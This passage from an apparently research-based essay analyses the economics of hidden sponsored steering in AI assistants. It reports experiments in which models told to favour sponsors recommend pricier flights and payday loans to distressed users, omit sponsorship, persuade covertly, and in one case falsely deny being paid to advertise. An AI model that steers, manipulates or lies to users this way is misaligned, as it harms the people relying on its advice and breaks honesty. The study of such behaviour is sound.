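But the experiment made it unusually easy for users to protect themselves. Both flights were already in the conversation, so the assistant could not leave out the cheaper one. If a traveller relies on the assistant's own search, even a neutral table could omit the cheaper flights. The most successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that rule worked nearly as well without a table. A user can give such a rule only if she already knows what a good answer looks like, and someone asking about insomnia has no simple measure like price for ranking the options.

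The bias in the flight experiment also came from instructions at the start of the conversation, and bias from training may be harder to remove with a prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured job candidates and technologies aligned with themselves, though no prompt had asked them to. A statistically strong preference remained in all six follow-up experiments that told the models to be "neutral and unbiased". However, nobody had paid for this bias, and the instruction was vaguer than a request for the cheapest flight. The vaguest request in the flight experiment, for an independent adviser, was also the least effective.

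Users could also put the same question to several assistants. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults models from competing drug companies. Each model favours its maker's drug, but if every company takes part, the biases cancel out on average. More generally, comparing answers works only if the user's interests lie within the range of the providers' interests. It would fail if every assistant earned more from expensive flights, because their answers would then all be biased in the same direction.

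People also don't always do what they know they should. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played renters and sellers. The renters read the terms on 82.5 per cent of days but cancelled an unwanted extra in time on only 36 per cent of rentals. When an assistant gave them a concrete plan, that figure rose to 93 per cent. People may well behave differently from these simulated renters, who read far more small print than real customers do. Still, informed users who have to remember a precaution for every question may sometimes forget it and generate a commission anyway.

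### A borrower who cannot ask for the cheapest option

In another experiment, Maier and colleagues told a general assistant to promote three payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted these replies with a keyword search, so they included some that mentioned a lender only to warn against it. After reading 30 replies, they estimated that this error was below 2 per cent.

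They did not test the table request on this user, and it isn't clear that it would help her. A neutral table of payday lenders would show her the cheapest payday loan, but she may need to hear about a repayment plan or a charity instead. Maier and colleagues argue that she cannot shop around, and that only safety training of the model can protect her.

In the adapted model, the borrower's avoidance cost may be higher than her loss, which is probably much larger than the lender's commission. An unbiased assistant would therefore be a better deal for her. But to win her as a customer, a rival would have to reach her before she asked for help, and a borrower in distress may be among the users least likely to suspect that the answer is biased.

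The same researchers are more optimistic about ordinary purchases. They expect comparison sites and better-educated users to hold the extra cost of sponsored products down to the cost of a comparison query, a fraction of a cent. That limit would protect users who make the query, but in the adapted model a naive user doesn't make it, however cheap it is, and pays the full $12.

Education would still do some good. If it cut the share of naive users from 90 to 60 per cent, the subscription would rise from $2.80 to $5.20. The cost to users who learned would fall from $14.80 to $7.20, while the cost to those still naive would rise to $17.20. The average cost per user would fall from $13.80 to $13.20, because each precaution costs $2 and avoids a net loss of $4, the user's loss minus the maker's gain. In the hotel market, by contrast, education added waste as long as hotels kept hiding their charges.

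The prediction that the remaining naive users would pay more is less certain. Huang and Xiao tested a similar prediction by giving half of their simulated renters an assistant that could cancel the extra. In a forecast based on fixed rules of behaviour, renters without assistants paid $3.60 a day more. In the test itself, sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40 per rental but also cut their fees, and unassisted renters paid only $0.38 a day more, an amount the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Makers of AI assistants might likewise reduce steering as more users saw through it. However, the sellers were language models using a pricing tool, so the result shows that such a response is possible but not that companies would choose it.

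### When an adviser's bias hurts

The adapted model takes L as given, but in practice L depends on how sellers respond to favourable treatment. The economists Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor model this response in *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019), which has two sellers and an adviser that belongs to one of them. Some customers know which product suits them best. The rest follow the adviser, which sends them to its owner when both products suit them almost equally well.

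Suppose two sellers are equally good, 80 of every 100 customers rely on the adviser, and it misdirects a tenth of those customers to the seller it favours. That seller then serves 58 customers instead of 50. Because it has eight extra customers it did not have to compete for, it gains more from raising its profit on each sale. The effect on customers depends on how it raises that profit.

De Cornière and Taylor use "conflict" to describe cases where a higher profit per sale comes with a worse deal for the customer. Conflict is normal in markets where sellers compete mainly on price, where the favoured seller charges more and the adviser sends it more customers. Under conflict, bias always harms customers as a group, because some buy the wrong product and the favoured product becomes a worse deal.

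The opposite case is congruence, where a higher profit per sale goes with a better deal for the customer. A free map service funded by advertising might be an example, since advertisers may pay more to appear beside better content. A guaranteed audience gives the favoured service a reason to invest in quality. Customers can gain overall if quality costs little to improve and the products are similar enough that being steered to the less suitable one does little harm.

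The traveller to Lisbon is in a market of the first kind. If the assistant reliably sends people to the sponsoring airline, the airline has less reason to keep its fare at $610. An assistant that favours its maker's own free calendar or map could be in a market of the second kind, and its users might lose little or even benefit. De Cornière and Taylor model only one adviser, so they show how bias affects customers but leave open whether a competing adviser would remove it.

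The harm may also spread beyond the users of biased assistants. *Intermediation and Steering*, a theoretical article in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, finds that steering raises both commissions and product prices. If an airline charges everyone the same fare and includes the commission in it, a traveller with an unbiased assistant pays part of the commission too. Because she would pay that part whichever assistant she used, it gives her no reason to switch.

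### Where steering differs from a hidden fee

A hotel gains exactly what its guest pays for parking, but steering lowers the quality of advice, and the user can lose much more than the commission. Part of the difference goes to the sponsor, and part may benefit nobody. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) similarly treats advertising in AI assistants as reducing the share of a model's capability that turns into useful help. Ji, Xu and Feng assume that users lose at least as much when the service is better, since a tenth of the value of excellent advice is more than a tenth of the value of poor advice. They also assume that better service makes advertising more valuable. Under these assumptions, L and r could both grow as assistants improve, so L > r could become more or less likely.

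Hidden low quality can sometimes work like a hidden fee. Murooka (2013), in *Deception under Competitive Intermediation*, studied competing advisers who earn commissions and can tell customers about a product's hidden flaw. If customers overvalue a product by $20, its seller can openly charge $20 more, which has the same effect as a hidden $20 fee. This equivalence holds only if the seller can profit from the mistake, so it fits the flight example better than the insomnia example.

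Murooka also adds a seller that the hotel market lacks, the one whose product advisers pass over. Suppose this seller's honest product is worth $10 more to customers than it costs to supply, and each customer consults two advisers. An adviser who exposes the flaw in the deceptive product also wins the other adviser's customers, so he can earn up to $10 on twice as many sales. To keep him quiet, the deceptive seller has to pay him $20 per sale, which it can afford only if the deception brings in at least $20 per sale. Advisers therefore expose small deceptions but not large ones. If the honest seller can reach customers directly, however, it always tells them about the flaw. In the Lisbon example, the airline with the $480 flight has its own reason to advertise the fare, whatever the makers of AI assistants do.

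A parking charge is also the same every night, whereas the size of a bias changes with the question. An assistant might earn nothing from a question about grammar and a lot from one about mortgages. De Cornière and Taylor note that if an adviser is biased on only a few kinds of question, and people don't know which, they may sensibly follow its advice on all of them. Even when customers in their model know the exact size of the bias, some bias remains, because a recommendation that is usually right is still worth following. So an informed user may neither leave nor take precautions. In the adapted model, by contrast, an informed user always does one or the other when e is small.

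The loss can also differ between people who ask the same question. When Maier and colleagues varied the traveller's wealth, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15 per cent of trials for a user with $500 and in 88 to 93 per cent for one with $200,000. Using a single L for everyone hides such differences, and a rival's warning about the average loss might seem exaggerated to one user and far too mild to another.

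The most serious difference is that users may never learn that steering left them worse off. Hidden fees become harder to sustain as customers discover them, but if nobody discovers the steering, the threshold stays at e/r, or 25 per cent naive users in the example, however long users keep the assistant. Users have no bill to object to, so steering is limited by what sponsors will pay and how poor a recommendation can be before it looks suspicious.

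Even a user who notices a pattern may not be able to tell what caused it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes how a model's maker could secretly raise the probability of words favouring a sponsor as the model writes. The sponsor's name may then come up more often, or the answer may mention a competitor's drawbacks and omit the sponsor's. Camargo offers no evidence that any company does this, but proves that nobody can tell from outputs alone whether one has. If an assistant recommends the same airline in 70 of every 100 conversations, the maker may be adjusting the probabilities, or the model may have learned the preference from ordinary text. The answers would be identical in both cases, so a rival company that measured the bias correctly would still need other evidence to show that somebody had paid for it.

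## Free assistants, many rivals and unbiased alternatives

In the adapted model, competition returns the income from steering to users through a lower subscription price, but only until the subscription is free. Suppose an assistant still costs $10 per user per month to run and 90 per cent of users are naive, but steering a naive user now earns $15 a month instead of $8. Steering then brings in an average of $13.50 per user, so the break-even price is $10 − $13.50, or −$3.50. To compete away all its profit, the maker would have to pay each user $3.50 a month.

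If the maker charges nothing instead, it keeps the $3.50. Zero is then a price floor, meaning that the visible price cannot fall below it. Unlike the hotels in Gabaix and Laibson's market, makers at a price floor earn more as a group by hiding than by revealing, so each would lose profit if anyone explained the steering to users.

*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017), the main study of such markets, gives several reasons why firms don't pay their customers. A bank that paid people to take its credit card would attract people who then did their spending on another card. In other markets, customers might suspect a catch. US law effectively stops mutual funds from offering discounts to new investors. The maker of an AI assistant would have much the same problem as the bank, since people could open accounts for the $3.50 and ask their shopping questions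 elsewhere.

The price floor also makes educating some users less costly for the rest. Earlier, the subscription price rose for everyone when some naive users learned about steering, but here it stays at zero as long as more than two thirds of users are naive. If a campaign cut the naive share from 90 to 70 per cent, the remaining naive users would pay no more than before, and the makers' profit would fall from $3.50 to 50 cents per user.

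### Where the profit goes

Makers that cannot cut their prices can still compete by offering higher usage limits or better models. If users value each dollar spent on extra service at a dollar, spending $3.50 has the same effect as paying them $3.50. If they value it at only 60 cents, makers may still spend the whole $3.50 to attract them, but users get only $2.10 of value and the other $1.40 is wasted.

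Only some of this spending weakens the maker's motive to stay quiet about steering. Higher usage limits cost the maker money for each user every month, so they reduce what it would lose if users left. A better model costs a lot to train, but the maker has already spent that money when it decides whether to expose steering, so it still earns $3.50 a month on each user it keeps. A company can therefore lose money overall and still have a good reason to stay quiet.

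Heidhues and colleagues likewise distinguish between the profit firms make from serving customers and what remains after the costs of entry and marketing. They expect firms to spend heavily on promoting products with hidden costs, because those products earn the most. That spending could include persuasive advertising, sales commissions, and real or merely apparent improvements.

Improving the service also does not remove the bias. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026), a theoretical paper on contracts for naive customers, finds that competition can eliminate firms' profits without correcting those customers' mistakes. The traveller to Lisbon might get a faster, more capable assistant and still book the $610 flight.

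### When a rival gains by exposing the bias

In the basic model of Heidhues and colleagues, several firms sell the same product. Each sets a visible price, which cannot go below a floor *f*, and a hidden price, which cannot exceed a ceiling *a*. All customers are naive at first, and buyers cannot avoid the hidden price. Any firm can reveal the hidden prices at no cost, and every customer then knows what every firm charges.

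If all firms hide, competition pushes the visible price down to f while the hidden price stays at a. A firm with market share s and cost c then earns s(f + a − c). By revealing the hidden prices it can win the whole market, but informed customers will pay no more than v − u, where v is the value of the product and u is the value of doing without it. Silence pays at least as well as exposure when

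s(f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c

All firms can keep hiding their prices if this holds for every one of them, but if it fails for even one, the hidden prices become known and competition removes the profits.

Suppose that all users of AI assistants are naive, and that steering costs each of them exactly the $15 it earns the maker. At a price of zero, a maker earns $5 on each of its users. If an assistant is worth $12 a month to a user, a maker could expose the steering, stop doing it, charge $12, and earn $2 on every user in the market. Two equal makers each earn $2.50 per user in the market if both stay quiet, so neither exposes the steering. With three, each earns only $1.67 by staying quiet, so a maker can earn more by exposing it.

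The smallest maker matters most because it has the least to lose. With 10 per cent of users, it would give up 50 cents per user in the market for a chance to earn $2, so it would expose the steering even if one rival had all the other users. Informed users strengthen the incentive to expose steering. In this model, they avoid an assistant that costs them more than it is worth, but would pay for an honest one. If 30 per cent of users were informed, each of two equal makers would earn only $1.75 by staying quiet, so exposing the steering would be more profitable even with only two makers.

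Makers have even more reason to expose hidden steering if an assistant is worth more to users than its full cost, including what they lose through steering. Suppose it is worth $20 a month. A maker could reveal that all assistants cost users $15 a month through steering, reduce its own steering to $14.90, and win the whole market. It would then earn $4.90 per user in the market instead of $2.50, so exposing the bias would be more profitable than hiding it, even with only two makers. This is encouraging, since many people probably get more from an assistant than they would lose through steering.

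But the argument holds only if users cannot protect themselves. If they could avoid the steering for $2, the curse of debiasing would apply again, however many rivals there were. Competition between many makers is therefore more likely to expose bias in advice that users cannot easily check, such as advice about insomnia, than in flight recommendations. A rival may also find it harder, though, to prove bias in such advice.

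The warning also has to be cheap. If a warning campaign cost $1 per user in the market, exposure in the $12 example would earn only $1, and up to five equal makers could all stay quiet. Heidhues and colleagues found that if hiding and revealing are both possible outcomes when warnings are free, even a tiny warning cost leaves hiding as the only equilibrium. Wenzel found that when disclosure costs money, adding firms may not steadily increase disclosure.

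However many rivals there are, none will gain by exposing the others' hidden charges if the product costs more to supply than the value it adds over the alternative. Suppose an assistant costs $10 a month to supply but is worth only $8 a month more to users than an ordinary search engine. An honest maker could not charge enough to cover its costs, so it would gain nothing by exposing its rivals. The share of informed users makes no difference either, because they don't buy the product. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that if an industry attracts many new firms and its charges stay hidden, its product is probably wasteful in this sense. That seems unlikely for a general-purpose assistant, but it might be true of a shopping assistant that adds little to a price-comparison site.

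### How an unbiased alternative can protect a biased one

One might expect an unbiased assistant to put pressure on biased ones. Heidhues and colleagues show how it can do the opposite.

Consider again the assistant worth $20, for which hidden bias could not last even with two makers. Suppose at least two companies also offer an equally useful unbiased assistant, and competition keeps its price at its cost of $10. Informed users buy the unbiased assistant because they know the free one really costs them $15. Naive users think the free one costs them nothing, so they choose it over paying $10.

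A maker of the free assistant no longer gains by exposing the steering. Before, it could keep the users it had warned at a total cost to them of $14.90 each. Now those users can get an unbiased assistant for $10, so the maker would have to match that price and earn nothing. It earns more by staying silent, because it keeps making $5 on each naive user. The companies selling the unbiased assistant have no reason to warn anyone either, because they would make no profit on the customers they gained.

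This separation requires the honest product to offer at least as much value over its cost as the deceptive one does. It also requires naive customers to prefer the deceptive product at the prices they can see:

v − f > w − k

Here w is the value of the honest product and k is its cost, which is also its price under competition. When both conditions hold, firms can keep deceiving naive customers no matter how many firms compete or what share of customers are informed. In the example, naive users lose $5 a month compared with buying the unbiased assistant. They would have been better off if nobody had sold that assistant separately, because rivals would then have exposed the steering.

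In the model, every firm can sell both products. A maker could similarly offer a free assistant with hidden bias and a paid one without it. The users most likely to object would move to the paid plan, leaving the free one to those least likely to suspect anything. Some companies already sell paid plans without labelled ads, but nobody has shown that their free plans contain hidden bias.

Naive customers may also overestimate the value of a deceptive product, which makes the separation easier to sustain. This could easily happen with advice, since a user who never learns that a recommendation was poor may keep rating the assistant highly.

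An unbiased assistant would compete better if it were also free. Suppose it earns $10 per user from labelled ads, enough to cover its costs. Price would then give naive users no reason to choose the biased assistant. A user who heard a warning could switch for free instead of staying and spending $2 on precautions, so the curse of debiasing would disappear.

However, the biased maker could show the same ads and spend its hidden commissions on a better model. Informed users would stay with it if the improvement was worth more to them than the $2 they spent on precautions. Heidhues and colleagues reach a related result for two products that can both hide charges and both sell at the price floor: the inferior product keeps its naive customers if they value it more than the other before counting the hidden price. Much would therefore depend on whether hidden commissions could pay for improvements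 that users noticed.

### When the honest seller educates everyone

Sellers of the unbiased assistant did not tell naive users about the steering because competition left them no profit on new customers. But if one seller can run an unbiased assistant for $8 a month while its competitors need $10, it can charge just under $10 and earn about $2 a month on each user. That seller would want naive users to learn about the steering and switch.

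Whether it tells them depends on how much it earns from its own biased assistants. Heidhues and colleagues find that it stays silent only if its advantage is no greater than its own share of the hidden profits. A company with no biased assistant loses no hidden profits by exposing the bias, so it will tell everyone. If it also ran a free biased assistant with half of the naive users, exposing the bias would cost it $2.50 for every naive user in the market and gain it only $2.

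Heidhues and colleagues' real-world example is Vanguard, an investment company that mostly sells index funds, which follow the market at low cost. Vanguard has tried for decades to teach investors why fees matter, as the model predicts for a specialist. But it has spent little on advertising. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and budgeted $8 million for advertising, about the same as a fund company a hundredth of its size. Heidhues and colleagues attribute the low spending to Vanguard's low profit margins. Between 1975 and 2012, the number of US funds that try to beat the market rose from 426 to 7,223, even though many researchers think most of them are worse for investors than index funds. Some economists disagree.

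Anthropic's campaign about keeping ads out of Claude looks like the work of such a specialist, though it mainly targets labelled advertising rather than hidden bias. A company with a distinctive product can expect to win many of the users it persuades. If several companies offered similar assistants and made the same promise, they would share the benefit of its campaign, and it would have less reason to pay for one. So although more competition among biased assistants can encourage a company to expose their bias, more competition among unbiased ones can discourage it.

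A specialist may also educate only some users. Heidhues and colleagues expect this when a few customers are cheap to reach and the rest are expensive. A maker might, for example, advertise to people who already follow technology news and leave the least suspicious users on biased assistants. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* cites earlier work by Johnen suggesting that firms may even educate some customers to soften competition and earn more from those who remain naive.

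### Experiments with people playing the firms

Economists have tested some of these predictions in laboratory markets, where participants play firms and earn money from their sales. In Normann and Wenzel's experiment, firms often hid the add-on when only two competed in a market. If one firm undercut its rival's visible price, the rival could retaliate by revealing the add-on, which would reduce both firms' profits. This threat helped both firms keep their visible prices high. A rival's power to expose hidden costs may therefore discourage price cuts without customers ever learning about those costs.

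Other experiments found a weaker benefit from having more firms. *Price complexity in laboratory markets* (2024), by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, studied sellers who could make their prices complicated. Complexity raised the prices buyers paid by about 69 per cent with two sellers and 38 per cent with four. Still, buyers made more mistakes when there were more sellers to compare. *Choosing not to compete* (Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2017) reviews an experiment by Kalaycı in which adding sellers did not change how complex their offers were, and another by Shchepetova in which markets with more firms had more complex products and higher prices.

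In an experiment reported in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2025), even six sellers could keep a market confusing. They sold imaginary phones to ten buyers over 20 rounds. Each seller could add up to six extra features, each with its own value and price. Buyers saw the basic prices at once but had to click through the features one by one, and paid a small charge for every second they spent.

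When the extra features were worth more than they cost to produce, sellers kept about a third of the gains from trade, even in the later rounds. Buyers looked at no more than one product in roughly 40 per cent of cases, and sellers tended to put the worst features last. When the same people traded but buyers could see each phone's overall value at a glance, prices fell to about cost within a few rounds.

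When the extra features added complexity but no value, however, half of the markets became simpler over time, and buyers there eventually received almost all the gains. The other half stayed complex. Fehr and Wu suggest that buyers began to avoid complicated phones after noticing that they were usually worse deals. Buyers had no such reason to avoid them when complicated phones were usually better. An AI assistant that combines useful new abilities with hidden bias resembles the market with valuable features, where buyers did not eliminate the sellers' hidden advantage.

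Sellers in that experiment could simplify their own phones but could not warn buyers about a competitor's. They were also anonymous, so an honest seller could not build a reputation. Both features probably made openness less rewarding than it would be for a well-known AI company.

Crosetto and Gaudeul found that firms are more likely to keep customers confused when they can watch each other. In their markets, three firms sold to computer-simulated customers and chose both their prices and whether to make their products easy to compare. When firms could see what their competitors did, they kept their offers hard to compare and their prices high, because they expected a price war if any of them did otherwise. Surprisingly, prices in these markets were highest when many customers would have chosen the cheapest product if they could compare. When firms had no information about competitors, having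 many such customers led them to make their offers comparable, and profits were lowest. AI companies can easily see each other's prices and advertising, so a company considering a campaign against hidden bias would have to expect a response from its rivals.

A firm's fame can matter, as can the number of its competitors. In Gu and Wenzel's (2015) *Putting on a Tight Leash and Levelling Playing Field*, 168 participants acted as sellers in two-seller markets for 25 rounds. Each market had 100 computerised buyers, and each seller could choose to make 40 of them unable to compare prices. The better-known seller received 90 per cent of these confused buyers. In one variation, a consumer protection policy reduced the number each seller could confuse to 20. In another, the sellers were closer in fame, and the better-known one received 60 per cent of the confused buyers. The results below are for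 the last ten rounds.

| | Basic market | Consumer protection | More equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-known seller chose to confuse | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Lesser-known seller chose to confuse | 7% | 43% | 58% |
| Confused buyers, out of 100 | 41.6 | 27.4 | 61.1 |
| Average price, out of a maximum of 100 | 69.0 | 50.5 | 74.5 |

The lesser-known seller was usually open when the famous one would get most of the confused buyers, but it hid far more often when it could expect a larger share of them. A small AI company may likewise have more reason to be open than one as famous as its rival. The protection policy also led the lesser-known seller to hide more, but buyers still gained from it overall.

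These figures may overstate how open real companies would be. Under the protection policy, the lesser-known seller earned about 30 per cent more when it joined in confusing customers, yet it declined more than half the time. Joining in also almost doubled the better-known seller's profit, and Gu and Wenzel suggest that some participants disliked falling so far behind. Managers might feel the same if their careers depend on beating a competitor, but a company that cared only about its own profit would join in to earn the extra 30 per cent.

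## What sponsored models do, and who notices

A maker can expose a rival's bias only if it can detect the bias and convince users that it exists. The economic models in the previous sections assume it can do both. Several research teams have tested how realistic that assumption is by giving AI models a sponsor, recording what the models recommend, and asking people what they noticed.

The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so their experiments show how models behave under such instructions and how people react, but are not evidence that any company gives these instructions to a deployed assistant.

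### Models told to favour a sponsor

Maier and colleagues took their flight experiment from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The April version of that paper covers 23 models, the newest from late 2025. There too, the models chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price, and the user's job and circumstances suggested whether he was rich or poor. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, apparent wealth and whether the model worked through the problem before answering.

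xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83 per cent of trials. When the user seemed poor, 8 of the 23 models still recommended it more than half the time, and only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended it less than 30 per cent of the time.

Three further tests looked at other ways of serving a sponsor. In the first, the user had already asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. In the second, the user wanted help with a maths problem and the sponsors sold study services. The third was the payday loan test that Maier and colleagues later repeated. Four of the best-known models behaved as follows:

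| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably | 0–4% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 93–97% |
| Did not say that the flight was sponsored | 95–100% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 35–38% |
| Solved the maths problem but also promoted a study service | 25% | 0% | 39% | 47% |
| Promoted a payday lender | 0–1% | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more |

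The ranges cover rich and poor users, and models with and without reasoning. The first two rows count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. No model did best on every test. Claude hardly ever praised the sponsored flight or promoted the loans, but it almost never told the user about the sponsorship. Grok pushed the sponsored flight hardest but was also the most likely of the four to say it was sponsored. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service, yet it promoted payday lenders to a user in financial trouble. An auditor who tested an assistant only on homework would therefore learn little about how it handles loans.

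Across all the models, replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21 per cent of the time and its sponsorship 65 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops. The models steered users by choosing what to mention and how to describe it, so a competitor would have had no lie to quote in an advertisement.

Reasoning did not reliably protect users. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 17 percentage points for users who seemed rich. For users who seemed poor, it lowered the rate by 9 points on average, but the margin of error was larger than 9 points. When the researchers varied both the user's wealth and the airline's commission, most models responded to wealth, while the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. Models still recommended the more expensive flight in 21 per cent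 of trials when the user could afford only the cheaper one, and in 31 per cent when the user could afford neither.

Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore publish an honest instruction and still have a biased assistant, perhaps without knowing it.

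All of this bias appeared when models were given a short written instruction and a choice between two flights. Wu and colleagues did not test models that a company had trained to favour a sponsor, or assistants that search the web and remember earlier conversations. Qwen3.6, a newer model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, still chose the sponsored flight in 73 per cent of Maier and colleagues' trials.

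### Choosing a book with a persuasive chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers picked a fifth of the titles at random to be "sponsored", so these books were on average no better or worse than the others.

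Each participant used one of five shopping systems. The first was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The second was a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The third was a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The fourth had the same instructions, but participants were warned that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. The fifth was a chatbot instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

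| System | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

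Someone choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat. The wording did change people's choices. On Qiu and Mei's measure, influence was about 0.41 for the persuasive chatbot and about 0.21 for the one that hid its intent.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by making the alternatives sound worse. They attached warnings and caveats to books without a sponsor, or described them flatly, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions. But the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

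Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias, and asked those who said yes to name the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of a participant's named books that really were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3 per cent of participants said they noticed bias, and on average 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the 17.9 per cent in the table. So the participants who noticed bias could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting, but they were less than a quarter of the group.

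Hiding the persuasion halved the chatbot's influence but cut the share of people who noticed bias by only about a third, from 22.3 to 14.6 per cent. A maker worried about exposure might still hide the persuasion, but one that expected users to stay even if they noticed bias would have little reason to.

Salvi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences in how persuasive they were. In Wu and colleagues' results, however, Claude and Grok differed widely. This is probably because Wu and colleagues told the models about a sponsorship deal, whereas Salvi and colleagues ordered them to persuade. Training that helps a model resist an operator's hint may not help it resist a direct order.

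### What labels and the truth changed

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. If everyone who heeded the warning went back to choosing sponsored books 20 per cent of the time, then only about 14 per cent of the people it might have helped heeded it. In the adapted model from earlier, 90 per cent of users start out naive, and hiding bias stops being profitable once that share falls below 25 per cent. To make hiding unprofitable, 72 per cent of naive users would have to heed a warning.

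That comparison probably understates how well warnings work in general. A participant could have read the label, understood it and still wanted the book. The sponsored books cost no more on average than the others, so participants lost little by ignoring the label. A rival could give a far more alarming warning about a flight that costs $130 too much.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let participants decide again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. People who had used the search page barely changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout, which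 suggests that they had learned less from the labels than from the researchers' explanation.

Most participants who kept the book therefore kept a choice that a sponsor had influenced, though they may simply have liked the book. Since they had heard the full truth from a neutral source, the result suggests that a rival can't count on outrage to bring in customers.

### Ads woven into ordinary answers

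In another experiment, described in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product placements into its replies. The 179 participants thought they were judging its personality. They planned meals, wrote cover letters and did similar tasks with one of three versions: no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

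Between 67 and 88 per cent of the people who received ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant who saw the online-learning services Coursera and LinkedIn assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. People rated GPT-4o as more helpful and credible with unlabelled ads than without ads, and some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. In tests without users, the ads made the model slightly worse at several tasks.

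About half of the people who used the labelled version missed the label. *Ads That Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues), a later presentation of the study, reports that only two people clicked on the label. More asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later complained that it had lied. Asking an assistant whether it is biased is the easiest test a user could try, and here the answer was falsely reassuring.

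With about 30 people in each group, small differences between the versions mean little. The chatbot also inserted an ad whenever one was even loosely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation on average. Tang and colleagues point out that a commercial service might insert ads less often, which would make them harder to spot.

A third experiment, described by Zac and Gal in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, used real money. It gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and they could keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search, one used ChatGPT, one used Gemini, and a fourth used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. The fourth group spent over a euro more than the ordinary search group, but its clothes had no better customer ratings, and nobody seems to have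 detected the steering.

People who used the AI assistants also reported less trust in them than searchers reported in search, but still spent more. General distrust of AI evidently does not make someone an informed user.

### How many users are naive

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 78 per cent of people noticed no bias in the persuasive chatbot, and 85 per cent noticed none when it hid its intent. These figures may overstate the naive share α, because some people who noticed no bias may have protected themselves in another way, such as by always checking prices. But both are far above the 25 per cent at which hiding becomes profitable in the adapted model. Even if two thirds of the 78 per cent had protected themselves, the remaining 26 per cent would just be enough.

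But in one respect, 78 per cent is too high an estimate of α. A naive user ignores possible bias when choosing an assistant, and participants in the experiments did not choose one. Someone can miss a particular piece of steering and still be informed, because she expects assistants to be biased and routinely compares prices. Salvi and colleagues ruled out that precaution by asking participants not to look the books up elsewhere.

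In other respects, the experiments' estimate of the naive share may be too low. The participants read e-books regularly, so they knew more about the product than most people know about mortgages or insomnia. The researchers also asked them directly whether they had noticed any bias, a question that can itself arouse suspicion and that users at home are rarely asked. On balance, the experiments make a large naive share plausible. But the 25 per cent threshold comes from invented figures for commissions and avoidance costs, and nobody has measured either in a real assistant.

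The experiments provide even less evidence about how α changes over time. Each lasted one session of roughly ten to thirty minutes, but whether hidden charges persist depends partly on how long naive customers go on paying before they learn. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could either build trust in the assistant or make people more sceptical.

Nearly all of the participants in Tang and colleagues' study had used ChatGPT before, and some recognised the ads at once because, as one put it, most chatbots "do not do that". This suggests that they had learned what an assistant without ads sounds like. If several popular assistants began to promote products in their answers, new users would have no ad-free assistant to compare them with. People who now see labelled ads in ChatGPT every day may be quicker to suspect unlabelled ones, or may come to assume that anything without a label is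 unpaid.

To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users for months, let them switch assistants, and vary how much the users learned about their past choices.

### What an outsider can measure

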